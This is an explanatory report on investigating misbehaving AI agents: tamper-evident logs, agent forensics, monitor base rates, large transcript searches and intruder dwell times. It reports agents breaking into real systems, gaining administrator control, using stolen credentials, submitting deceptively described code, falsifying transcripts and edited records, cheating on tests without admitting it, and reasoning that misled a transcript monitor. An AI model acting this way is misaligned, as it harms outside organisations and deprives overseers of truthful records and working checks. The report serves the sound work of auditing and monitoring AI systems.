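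The recorder also deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that it varies between models, may contain private material, and may be something the model's provider forbids customers to log. But in several of the 2026 incidents, the reasoning was the clearest sign that an agent knew it had reached a real system. An organisation that wanted to protect that evidence would have to add the transcript to the tamper-evident record.

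*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a tree-based log for agents that run on a person's own computer. PunkGo treats the agent as untrusted and is designed to stop it from changing past entries. It typically took under 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof, which shows that a given entry is in the log, took up 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as expected for a log of that size.

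That protection ends if the agent gains administrator control of the computer, because it could then alter the stored log directly and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case and leaves trusted hardware and outside copies of the root for future work. The exclusion matters because agents in OpenAI's tests gained full control of a machine in a research cluster in July. A log like PunkGo's would not have protected well against those agents, though it would against an agent with ordinary permissions.

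*NovaFabric* instead seals the record of a complete run with a signature, a trusted time-stamp and an entry in a tree-based log. This is convenient for an auditor, who receives the whole run as one package. But a seal can expose only later changes, so the record needs other protection during the run.

### What the guarantee covers

If a tamper-evident log is sound, a reader who has a trusted key or an authentic earlier root can detect changes to the entries it protects. This holds however skilled an AI agent is, unless the agent can break the cryptography, obtain the keys or corrupt whoever holds the outside evidence, such as a hash that a witness has already signed.

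But somebody has to check the log. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody can restore. Nobody opened Anthropic's January transcript until August. Tamper-evidence would have shown that nobody had altered it, but would not have made anyone open it sooner.

The guarantee does not prevent deletion, and it covers only what the system recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they did not aim for completeness, because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. If an entry is false when the system writes it, the chain can confirm only that nobody has changed it since.

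## Whether a log was true and complete when written

Suppose a company has an agent back up its customer database every night and record the result in a log that nobody can alter. One night the disk is full, and the agent misreads the error message and writes "backup completed, 02:00". The entry is false, and it will stay in the log unchanged for years. The same night, the agent copies a customer list from a shared drive that keeps no record of who reads its files. The copying isn't logged anywhere, so an auditor who checks the log will find it intact.

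Hash chains and witnesses would expose neither problem, because they protect an entry only after the system writes it. The false entry is easier to discover than the omission, because an auditor can look for the backup, while nothing in the log would lead anyone to ask about the customer list.

Readers can also misread a log when every entry is correct. In the earlier payroll example, the system correctly recorded that a shared account had logged in at 02:10, but the technician wrongly assumed that a clerk had logged in.

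### Who writes each record

An agent's run can leave records in at least five places, and the agent has much more influence over some of them than others.

| Record | Who or what writes it | How far the agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, reports and descriptions of its own work | The agent | Completely, because it composes them |
| Transcript | The scaffolding | The model supplies the reasoning and the requests; the rest is reliable while the agent cannot interfere with the scaffolding or its tools |
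| Machine's log | The operating system and other programs | Little with ordinary permissions, a great deal with administrator rights |
| Network records | Network devices, or the company that runs them | Usually only through the traffic it sends |
| Outside services' logs | The owner of each service | Through the names, messages and files it submits |

Even an independent record may contain material that the agent supplied. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, one GitHub account vouched for code that another had submitted. A log could accurately record that comment even though the comment was a lie. Agents in that test also reused one another's accounts, so a record of what an account did may not identify which agent did it.

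In an August analysis of the year's incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that investigators usually treat logs and repository histories as by-products of the conduct they are examining. In the UK case, the agent had created some of that material and later edited it to look harmless. The firm advises organisations to consider whether an agent needs write access to any system that may later serve as evidence. A coding agent often will, because it can't do its job without changing the repository. The organisation then needs a second record of those changes, stored elsewhere.

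### What one agent left on disk

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is one of the first systematic studies of the traces a personal AI assistant leaves on its user's computer. It examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, browser and messaging apps. A user can message OpenClaw on Telegram or WhatsApp and ask it to send an email, for example, and it works out which tools to use.

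The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to find where it was likely to store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine and performed a series of actions, saving a copy of the whole disk after each one. They compared successive copies to see which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. After filtering out the operating system's background changes, they checked the remaining files against what they had asked the agent to do, a check that an investigator of a real incident can't make.

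| Record | What it holds | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model's provider returned | Stays on disk under a new name if the session is deleted |
| Settings and their backups | The model in use, permissions and connected apps | Old versions show roughly what the settings were at a given time |
| Memory files | Facts the agent has noted about the user and the work | The agent and the user can both change them |
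| Scheduled-task history | When each task ran and how it ended | OpenClaw adds an entry for each run |
| Register of sub-agents | Which sub-agent received which task, and when | Entries are temporary, with a default limit of 60 minutes |
| Runtime log | Events inside the program, including the start and end of tool calls | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours when it starts up |

The session transcript was the richest source. An investigator can often use it to trace an action to a user's message, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning, and so judge whether the user asked for the action. The transcript also contains tool calls and reasoning that the user may never have seen, because OpenClaw often leaves them out of the chat.

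The runtime log provides a check on the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. But the log may last only a day, and Anthropic discovered its agents' break-ins weeks or months afterwards. After that long, an investigator of an OpenClaw incident would probably have only the transcript. Even when both files survive, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. They normally sit on a machine where the agent can run commands, and the same program writes both, so a mistake in what that program received could appear in each of them.

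When OpenClaw's main agent gives a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a "user", although no human wrote them. An investigator who read only that transcript could blame the owner for a request the owner never made. The main agent's records usually show where the instructions came from.

Some questions had no reliable answer in the files. OpenClaw doesn't store the model's full input for each decision, and it doesn't explicitly log which tools were available. An investigator can recover earlier versions of a memory file if the agent read or edited it during a session, but will miss any changes the user made directly. The transcript also contains only the reasoning that the model's provider chose to send. Leading models such as Claude and Gemini provide summaries, and the full reasoning is withheld or encrypted. Gruber and Hilgert still found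 the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative.

The same request sometimes left different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of things it checks periodically. An investigator who finds no scheduled task can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts were consistent from run to run, while the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied. The variation comes partly from randomness in the model and partly from changes in the agent's memory files and the outside services it consults.

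These findings cover one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. The researchers examined only files on disk, not network traffic or the computer's working memory, and did not test how long the evidence lasts. They also studied ordinary use, which is much easier to investigate than use by an agent that wants to hide something.

Other agent software may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for running several agents together. In that study, Walker and colleagues recovered no structured record of tool calls and no reasoning, partly because AutoGen's developers had retired its runtime logging. How much an investigator can learn may therefore depend more on the developers' decisions than on what the agent does.

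### Falsified transcripts

An agent can also falsify a transcript. Wijk and colleagues, the team from METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents' preparation for them was visible in the records. The cases the team noticed were obvious tests. The team found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many entries to achieve some further goal.

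They caution that they may have missed subtler cases, since successful falsification is meant to be hard to see. Even for the plain cases, 7% is probably too low, because their automated search overlooked several that they found by other means. They think nothing much worse happened, mainly because they saw crude experiments but no attempts of middling quality. An agent would probably have needed such intermediate attempts before it could falsify a transcript without leaving any sign. This argument is reasonable for agents that were sharing results on a message board, but it would be weaker for an agent working alone.

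The agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, so the 7% is a poor guide to how often or how well agents would falsify records to mislead a human investigator. They also made little effort to alter their written reasoning, where they discussed the plan openly.

The team saw some agents try to edit or delete messages on the message board, but saw none succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The team also had no transcripts from the few days before the copy. They thought significant tampering was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

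### Written reasoning as testimony

An agent's written reasoning is best treated like a witness's statement, as useful evidence that isn't enough on its own. The agent may be candid and still be wrong, or it may leave out whatever is awkward.

Anthropic made the second mistake in July, when its first report on its models' break-ins stated that Claude had "believed" the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. The evidence for the belief was largely that the models had written it down. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation. It now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on.

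The correction is based on experiments with Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from that run, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such a sign only three times, or in about 1% of cases. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, because the original model had been told it had no internet access and the copies had not.

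A second experiment makes the innocent explanation less convincing. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the live internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. So over a wide range, what the model wrote about its surroundings made little difference to what it did.

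Anthropic does not say that Mythos 5 lied. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. The corrected account is more convincing because it is more cautious about what the model believed.

The same reasoning also misled the monitor that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

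Another of Anthropic's incidents is a reason not to hide the reasoning from monitors altogether. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. The tool calls and results alone did not set off the monitor. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and look closely at any run where the two results disagree, though this would cost more and might well raise more false alarms.

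AI models that help with investigations can be swayed in a similar way. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, so a person who read only the summary would have received the agent's version of events.

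Reasoning that doesn't mention misbehavior is also weak evidence that a model behaved well. AISI studied cheating in its hacking tests and reports that every model it examined tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

Questioning a model afterwards can produce better answers, but they depend on the wording of the question. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack the real company, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The second answer is correct, but the model may have given it only because the question was pointed, so it is poor evidence of what the model was thinking during the attack.

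Outside investigators may have only summaries of a model's reasoning. According to Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of the cases, Anthropic could read its models' complete reasoning, while AISI had only summaries from the models' providers. AISI cautioned that the summaries may be less faithful than the original reasoning.

### Corroboration

Corroboration means checking one record against another produced separately. In the backup example, the storage system's list of files would show that no backup arrived at 02:00. If the agent sent the customer list outside the company, a network device might have recorded an unusually large transfer, even though the shared drive recorded nothing.

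The benefit of a second record depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each of two logs has a 1 in 50 chance of missing a particular action. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 2,500. But if both logs get their information from the same sensor, they will fail together, and the chance stays at 1 in 50. Most real pairs of records fall somewhere between these extremes.

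The strongest corroboration in the 2026 incidents came from records that different organisations held. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same credentials and server name in separate investigations. Even a few facts from a separate source can help. Wijk and colleagues estimated when agents had acted and tested their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls, which OpenAI had retrieved.

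Lowenstein Sandler suggests that organisations test their records before anything goes wrong. The test is to pick one important task that an agent performs and check whether the records alone show the agent's instructions, the credentials it used and the outside systems it contacted. The firm also suggests checking which records someone could edit and which would still exist after 90 days. On a standard installation, OpenClaw's runtime log would have disappeared well before then.

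If neither the machine nor the network recorded an action, their logs will match even though both are incomplete. Agreement between records also can't establish why an agent did something. AISI had transcripts, network records and public posts from its incident, and still could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Rerunning the agent doesn't settle this either, because the same starting point can lead to different behaviour. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The transcript is still good evidence that the model stopped, but Anthropic thinks the decision may have been luck, even though it looks like a good response to new information.

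## Finding rare misbehaviour in very large logs

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its fourth incident and found serious break-ins in only seven. No team could read more than a tiny fraction of that many, so even if every transcript was accurate and complete, a monitor had to pick out the ones worth reading. When misbehaviour is this rare, a monitor can judge almost every transcript correctly and still raise mostly false alarms.

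### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate of misbehaviour, *b*, and on two properties of the monitor. Its detection rate, *t*, is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable runs that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then:

*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs and misbehave in 100 of them, so that *b* is 1 in 10,000. A monitor that detects 90% of these raises 90 real alerts. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 runs, it raises 9,999 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the monitor classified 99% of the runs correctly. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate.

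| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Improving the detection rate helps much less. If a monitor caught all 100 cases but still flagged 1% of acceptable runs, only about 1% of the runs it flagged would still be real misbehaviour.

Ignoring *b* when judging an alarm is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 98% of them would be false. Axelsson expected staff to stop responding long before the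 share of false alarms got that high. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, although nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

A second monitor can help by checking what the first one flagged. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a second monitor with the same error rates would cut the 9,999 false alerts to about 100 and keep 81 of the 90 real ones, so 45% of the remaining alerts would be real. However, the two monitors together would miss 19 cases instead of ten. This calculation assumes that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both are AI models that can be misled by the same excuse, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

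### Alarms in practice

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks and deals with alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

The researchers then interviewed 21 staff at seven centres and found that "false positive" covers two things. Sometimes nothing relevant to security has happened. More often, according to the staff, the alert is correct but has an innocent explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a benign trigger. The sample is not representative, because they recruited people through senior managers they could reach. The distinction is still useful,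 because a better detector can reduce the first kind of false alarm, but recognising a benign trigger requires knowing what the organisation allows.

AI agents set off many false alarms when their job resembles misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff faced this problem in June when they had to interpret a port sweep by agents that were supposed to be hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to tell their monitors which targets and actions an exercise permits. This should help a monitor distinguish an attack on a practice machine from an attack on a stranger's machine.

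The best figures on real alerts come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre with a security team of nine. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million of its network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and tried to explain the 14.4 million that dated from December 2020 onwards. Benign triggers caused 49% of these and failed attacks caused 27%, while 24% remained unexplained. Successful attacks caused only 1,114, or about 0.01%. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

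An automatic system handled 45% of these alerts, leaving the staff about 13,800 a day. They still coped better than Axelsson's argument would suggest. The centre's records go back to 2002, and the team discovered about two-thirds of the successful attacks in them on the day the attack began. The records include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, but the staff had clearly not given up on alarms.

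One reason is that real attacks can set off many alerts together. In November 2021 an intruder entered one of the centre's database servers through an account with no password. The break-in itself raised no alert. The intruder used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which raised 1,101 alerts before an analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours later. Those alerts probably make up nearly all of the 1,114 in the true-attack category. A typical machine there averaged 0.14 alerts every four hours, so this server would have stood out to anyone who counted alerts per machine.

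The base-rate formula therefore depends on what the monitor is judging. A single action by an AI agent may look innocent even when the whole run looks suspicious. Grouping actions into runs, or alerts into machines, leaves fewer items to judge and more evidence about each. Grouping doesn't help with an intruder who triggers no alerts. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the study period.

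Staff can also dismiss a real alarm. Before the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed tool detected the thieves' malware. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to staff in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis staff may have distrusted the tool.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a test in which 12 staff at one operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figure. If this pattern is common, later investigators will often be unable to tell from a closed alarm why someone closed it.

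### Detectors that link events

Researchers have tried to make alerts more informative by linking events into a provenance graph, a map of which programs started other programs, opened files or made network connections. If a downloaded file launches a program that then reads the payroll database, the graph links the download, the launch and the database read. A detector learns what normal graphs look like and flags unusual parts. Researchers have reported almost perfect results for several of these systems, but two re-evaluations from 2026 give good reasons to doubt those results.

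*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined the code of nine such detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on a standard dataset, and only seven fell on items that its own answer key listed as part of the attack. Its reported precision was 0.938, which would normally mean that about 94% of its alarms were real. The score was that high because the scoring rule also gave credit for alarms within two links of a listed item. Such alarms might still help an analyst, but Moon and colleagues found that harmless items were often close to the attack too.

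The answer key, which lists the items that count as the attack, matters just as much. ThreaTrace's key lists 12,852 of the 357,173 items in the data, so choosing 994 items at random would have hit about 36 of them, five times as many as the detector did. Another research group's key for the same data lists only 46 items. ThreaTrace's alarms hit nine of those, when chance would usually give none. The same alarms therefore look worse than chance under the first key and much better under the second, and Moon and colleagues do not try to settle which key is right.

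Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine implementations used the test answers to choose which version of the model, or which alarm threshold, to report. A defender can't do this, because the answers aren't available before an attack. When the researchers removed this advantage from four configurations of two detectors, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.16 to 0.33, although the ranking of the detectors stayed the same.

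Thresholds can also be fragile. A common method raises an alarm for anything that scores higher than the most unusual item in a period of normal activity. A shorter period tends to have a lower maximum score, so more harmless items exceed it. In one test, setting the threshold from only part of a day's normal activity raised the typical number of false alarms from two to 464, with no change to the detector.

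In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors under stricter rules, using no data from the final test period to choose models or thresholds. They compared the detectors with a very simple alternative, which lists the program names and locations seen during training and flags any that are not on the list. On four datasets from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures.

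Sophisticated detectors can still be useful. On the dataset with the most complete and varied descriptions of events, Guerra and colleagues found that a more elaborate model of their own was clearly better than the other learned systems at ranking and recovering the processes involved. The logs in the other three datasets may have contained too little detail for a better model to use. An organisation with sparse logs might therefore gain more from recording more detail than from buying a more sophisticated detector.

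Guerra and colleagues also found that several systems could raise an alert about an attack without identifying enough of the processes involved to support an investigation. A security team using such a system might have to reconstruct most of the attack themselves. None of these tests involved AI agents. A list of familiar programs may work less well for an agent that has permission to use them, because detecting misbehaviour then depends on judging whether the agent used them for the right purpose.

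### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic searched for similarly rare incidents on a much larger scale. Its first search, in July, covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, spread across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly and used an AI agent for the search.

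This search missed a set of transcripts that included the January break-in and also came from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR.

For its second search, Anthropic collected 481 million transcripts from many more sources, including training runs, sub-agents and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of those transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 false alerts to check. Anthropic's summary does not give the actual number of false alerts.

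The initial scan looked for internet access rather than misbehaviour itself, so it could have missed an agent that deleted its operator's files or faked a test result without going online, unless the transcript happened to contain a web address. The search is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's agents had not broken into many other organisations' systems, but it provides little evidence about what they did inside Anthropic's own.

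It is also hard to tell how many break-ins the search could have missed. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed few others. If each incident had the same independent chance of being caught, a search that caught half of them would still find all four about one time in 16, and one that caught 80% would find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it set up the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar incident would have been.

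### Failures of coverage and of recognition

A failure of coverage occurs when a search leaves out the transcript containing the misbehaviour, so that even a good reader cannot find it. This is why the January incident took longer to emerge than the others. In a failure of recognition, someone examines the right evidence but misjudges it, as happened at Target.

When a company reviews a random sample of its transcripts, the share of misbehaviour it finds is theVshare of transcripts it reviews multiplied by the share of misbehaviour it recognises in them. If it reviews 10% of transcripts and recognises 90% of the misbehaviour in them, it finds 9% of all cases. Recognising every case in the sample would raise that only to 10%, while reviewing every transcript with the original accuracy would raise it to 90%.

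Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs with break-ins.

Reviewers at Anthropic have also failed to recognise real problems. The company's automated monitors correctly flagged some of its training environments as faulty, for example because a model could cheat in them. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Rarity is a weak explanation for these mistakes, because when Anthropic checked its training environments this spring, it flagged more than 10% for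 problems. The reviewers may have been overloaded, since the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

### What it cost to read 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much work close reading takes even after someone has found the right transcripts. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

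This comes to roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would have cost nearly $3 billion. Most of those transcripts were probably much shorter, and the METR and Redwood team asked many more questions about each run. Still, nobody could afford to read every transcript this closely, so a cheaper search has to come first, and it will determine which transcripts the careful readers see.

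OpenAI first gave the team too few transcripts, about 285, found by searching for terms connected with the intrusion. The team checked this set by trying to trace 100 random messages to its transcripts, as it later did with the fuller set. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six, and a larger check suggested that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board, which produced the nearly complete set.

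The researchers did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which was one of the most important findings in their report. Their AI classifier had already searched for deception and missed this, and they came across it in follow-up work. They then ran a search for tampering, which found 96 cases but missed a known one by the agent that had started the message board.

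### What AI readers improve and where they err

AI readers mainly increase how much of the logs can be reviewed. Anthropic could not have had people review 9.2 million transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues say their own investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI. Hugging Face also used AI agents to review its logs in hours.

AI agents are less reliable at judging what they read. One of the METR and Redwood team's agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

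The AI agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The team ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, which was too large for people to read, but did not have time to absorb much of what came out of some searches, including the one for agents evading security monitoring.

An AI reader might also deliberately mislead investigators. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have caught one. Repeating the most important searches with a different company's model would reduce this risk, though two models can still miss the same things.

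People can measure how much an AI reader misses by testing whether it finds cases they already know about, as the METR and Redwood team could with the agent that started the board. This works only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. To look for other kinds, people could read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reader judged harmless, but this is a weak check when misbehaviour is rare. If Anthropic's second search had missed ten serious cases, someone who read 10,000 of the remaining transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding even one.

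## How long human intruders stay unnoticed and how fast they learn

The known break-ins by misbehaving AI agents all date from 2026, so the record is too short to show whether agents are getting harder to catch. The record for human intruders is much longer. Mandiant's figures for median dwell time, the time an intruder goes unnoticed, go back to 2011, and the median has since fallen from more than a year to two weeks. Defenders have probably become better at finding intruders, but the median also falls when more intruders are criminals who announce themselves. Intruders who want to stay hidden still often do so for months. It is much less clear how fast they learn to hide.

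### Fifteen years of dwell times

The series opens with Mandiant's *M-Trends* report on 2011, which gives a median of 416 days unnoticed. Intruders probably stayed unnoticed at least as long before that. Dark Reading's *An Advanced Persistent Threat Reality Check* (2011) describes 120 organisations that had called in Mandiant over the previous 18 months. Intruders had first attacked most of them two years earlier, and often nobody could work out which machine had been infected first.

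The table combines figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* and *M-Trends 2026*. Some victims find the intruder themselves, while others learn of the intrusion from someone else, such as the police, a security company or an attacker demanding a ransom.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Median, victim found it | Median, someone else reported it | Share that victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
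| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
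| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The median time that intruders went unnoticed fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In every year with separate figures, victims who found the intruder themselves did so sooner than those who heard from someone else.

The share of victims who found the intruder themselves rose quickly after 2011, but since 2016 it has moved between 37% and 62% with no clear trend. Victims now learn of intrusions much sooner, but about half still learn of them from somebody else. In 2025, outside organisations told 34% of victims and the attackers told another 14%.

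One change in the table is probably an artefact. The median for cases that someone else reported rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, which Mandiant calls a significant increase. But *M-Trends 2025*, a summary by a Mandiant vice-president (Kutscher, 2025), gives separate 2024 medians of 26 days for intrusions reported by an outside organisation and five days for those reported by the attacker. The figure of 11 seems to combine the two groups. If the 2025 figure mostly excludes attackers' own messages, outside organisations were about as slow in 2025 as in 2024.

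### What the median leaves out

Like METR's catalogue of agent incidents, these figures include only cases that somebody found. If a spy got into a company in 2019 and is still there undetected, the case is not counted in any year's median.

At the other extreme, some intruders announce themselves. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them, and the demand ends the dwell time. In 2025, attackers revealed 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated. SecurityWeek points out that such cases lower the median dwell time even though the attacks succeeded, so a fall in the median doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are stopping more attacks.

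An invented example shows how far the mix of cases can move the median. A security firm investigates seven intrusions in its first year. In the second year, it has seven similar cases and four extra ransomware attacks. In the third year, its clients also discover two spies who had been in their systems for about two years.

| Year | Ransomware (days) | Other crime (days) | Spies (days) | Overall median |
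|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6 | 20, 40 | 150, 200, 250 | 40 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 20, 40 | 150, 200, 250 | 6 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 20, 40 | 150, 200, 250, 700, 800 | 20 |

The median alone would be misleading in both the second and third years. In the second year it falls from 40 days to 6, although the spies stay hidden exactly as long as before. In the third year it rises to 20 because the clients get better at detection and find two spies they had been missing.

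Ransomware can explain only part of the fall in the median time intruders went unnoticed. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) says that ransomware probably drove the drop from 16 days in 2022 to ten in 2023, because its share of cases rose from 18% to 23%. But Mandiant's median for cases without ransomware also fell, from 17 days to 13. Something else must have changed too, though it could be the mix of spies, fraudsters and thieves in those cases.

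Over the whole period, the change in the mix of cases matters more. The early reports dealt mainly with advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups, often working for governments, that settle into a network for the long term. The closest match in the latest data is espionage cases, which had a median of 122 days in 2025. That is about 70% below the 2011 median of 416 days, whereas the overall median fell by 97%. The comparison is rough, because the 2011 cases also included organised crime, but it suggests that defenders have made real progress against patient intruders, though much less than the overall figures imply.

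Recorded intrusion lengths can also be too short, because investigators can count only from the earliest evidence they find. If an intruder entered 400 days before detection but the oldest surviving trace is 200 days old, the intrusion may be recorded as lasting 200 days. This error is most likely in the longest intrusions, because their early logs have had the most time to expire, so it tends to make skilled intruders look easier to catch.

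Different firms also see different clients, so a gap between their figures doesn't necessarily mean that some intruders were stealthier. For 2024, Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares Mandiant's median of 11 days unnoticed with seven days from Unit 42, the incident team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and two from Sophos. Sophos's own median for cases without ransomware was one day among customers whose networks it was already monitoring and 11.5 days among organisations that called for help.

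Because firms' figures differ this much, a change of a few days in one firm's figures is weak evidence about intruders. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days probably reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The full report gives a simpler explanation, which is that Mandiant handled many long espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered, up from 8% the year before, while ransomware accounted for 13% of cases, down from 23% in 2023. That change in the mix of cases could raise the median by three days even if intruders had not become better at hiding.

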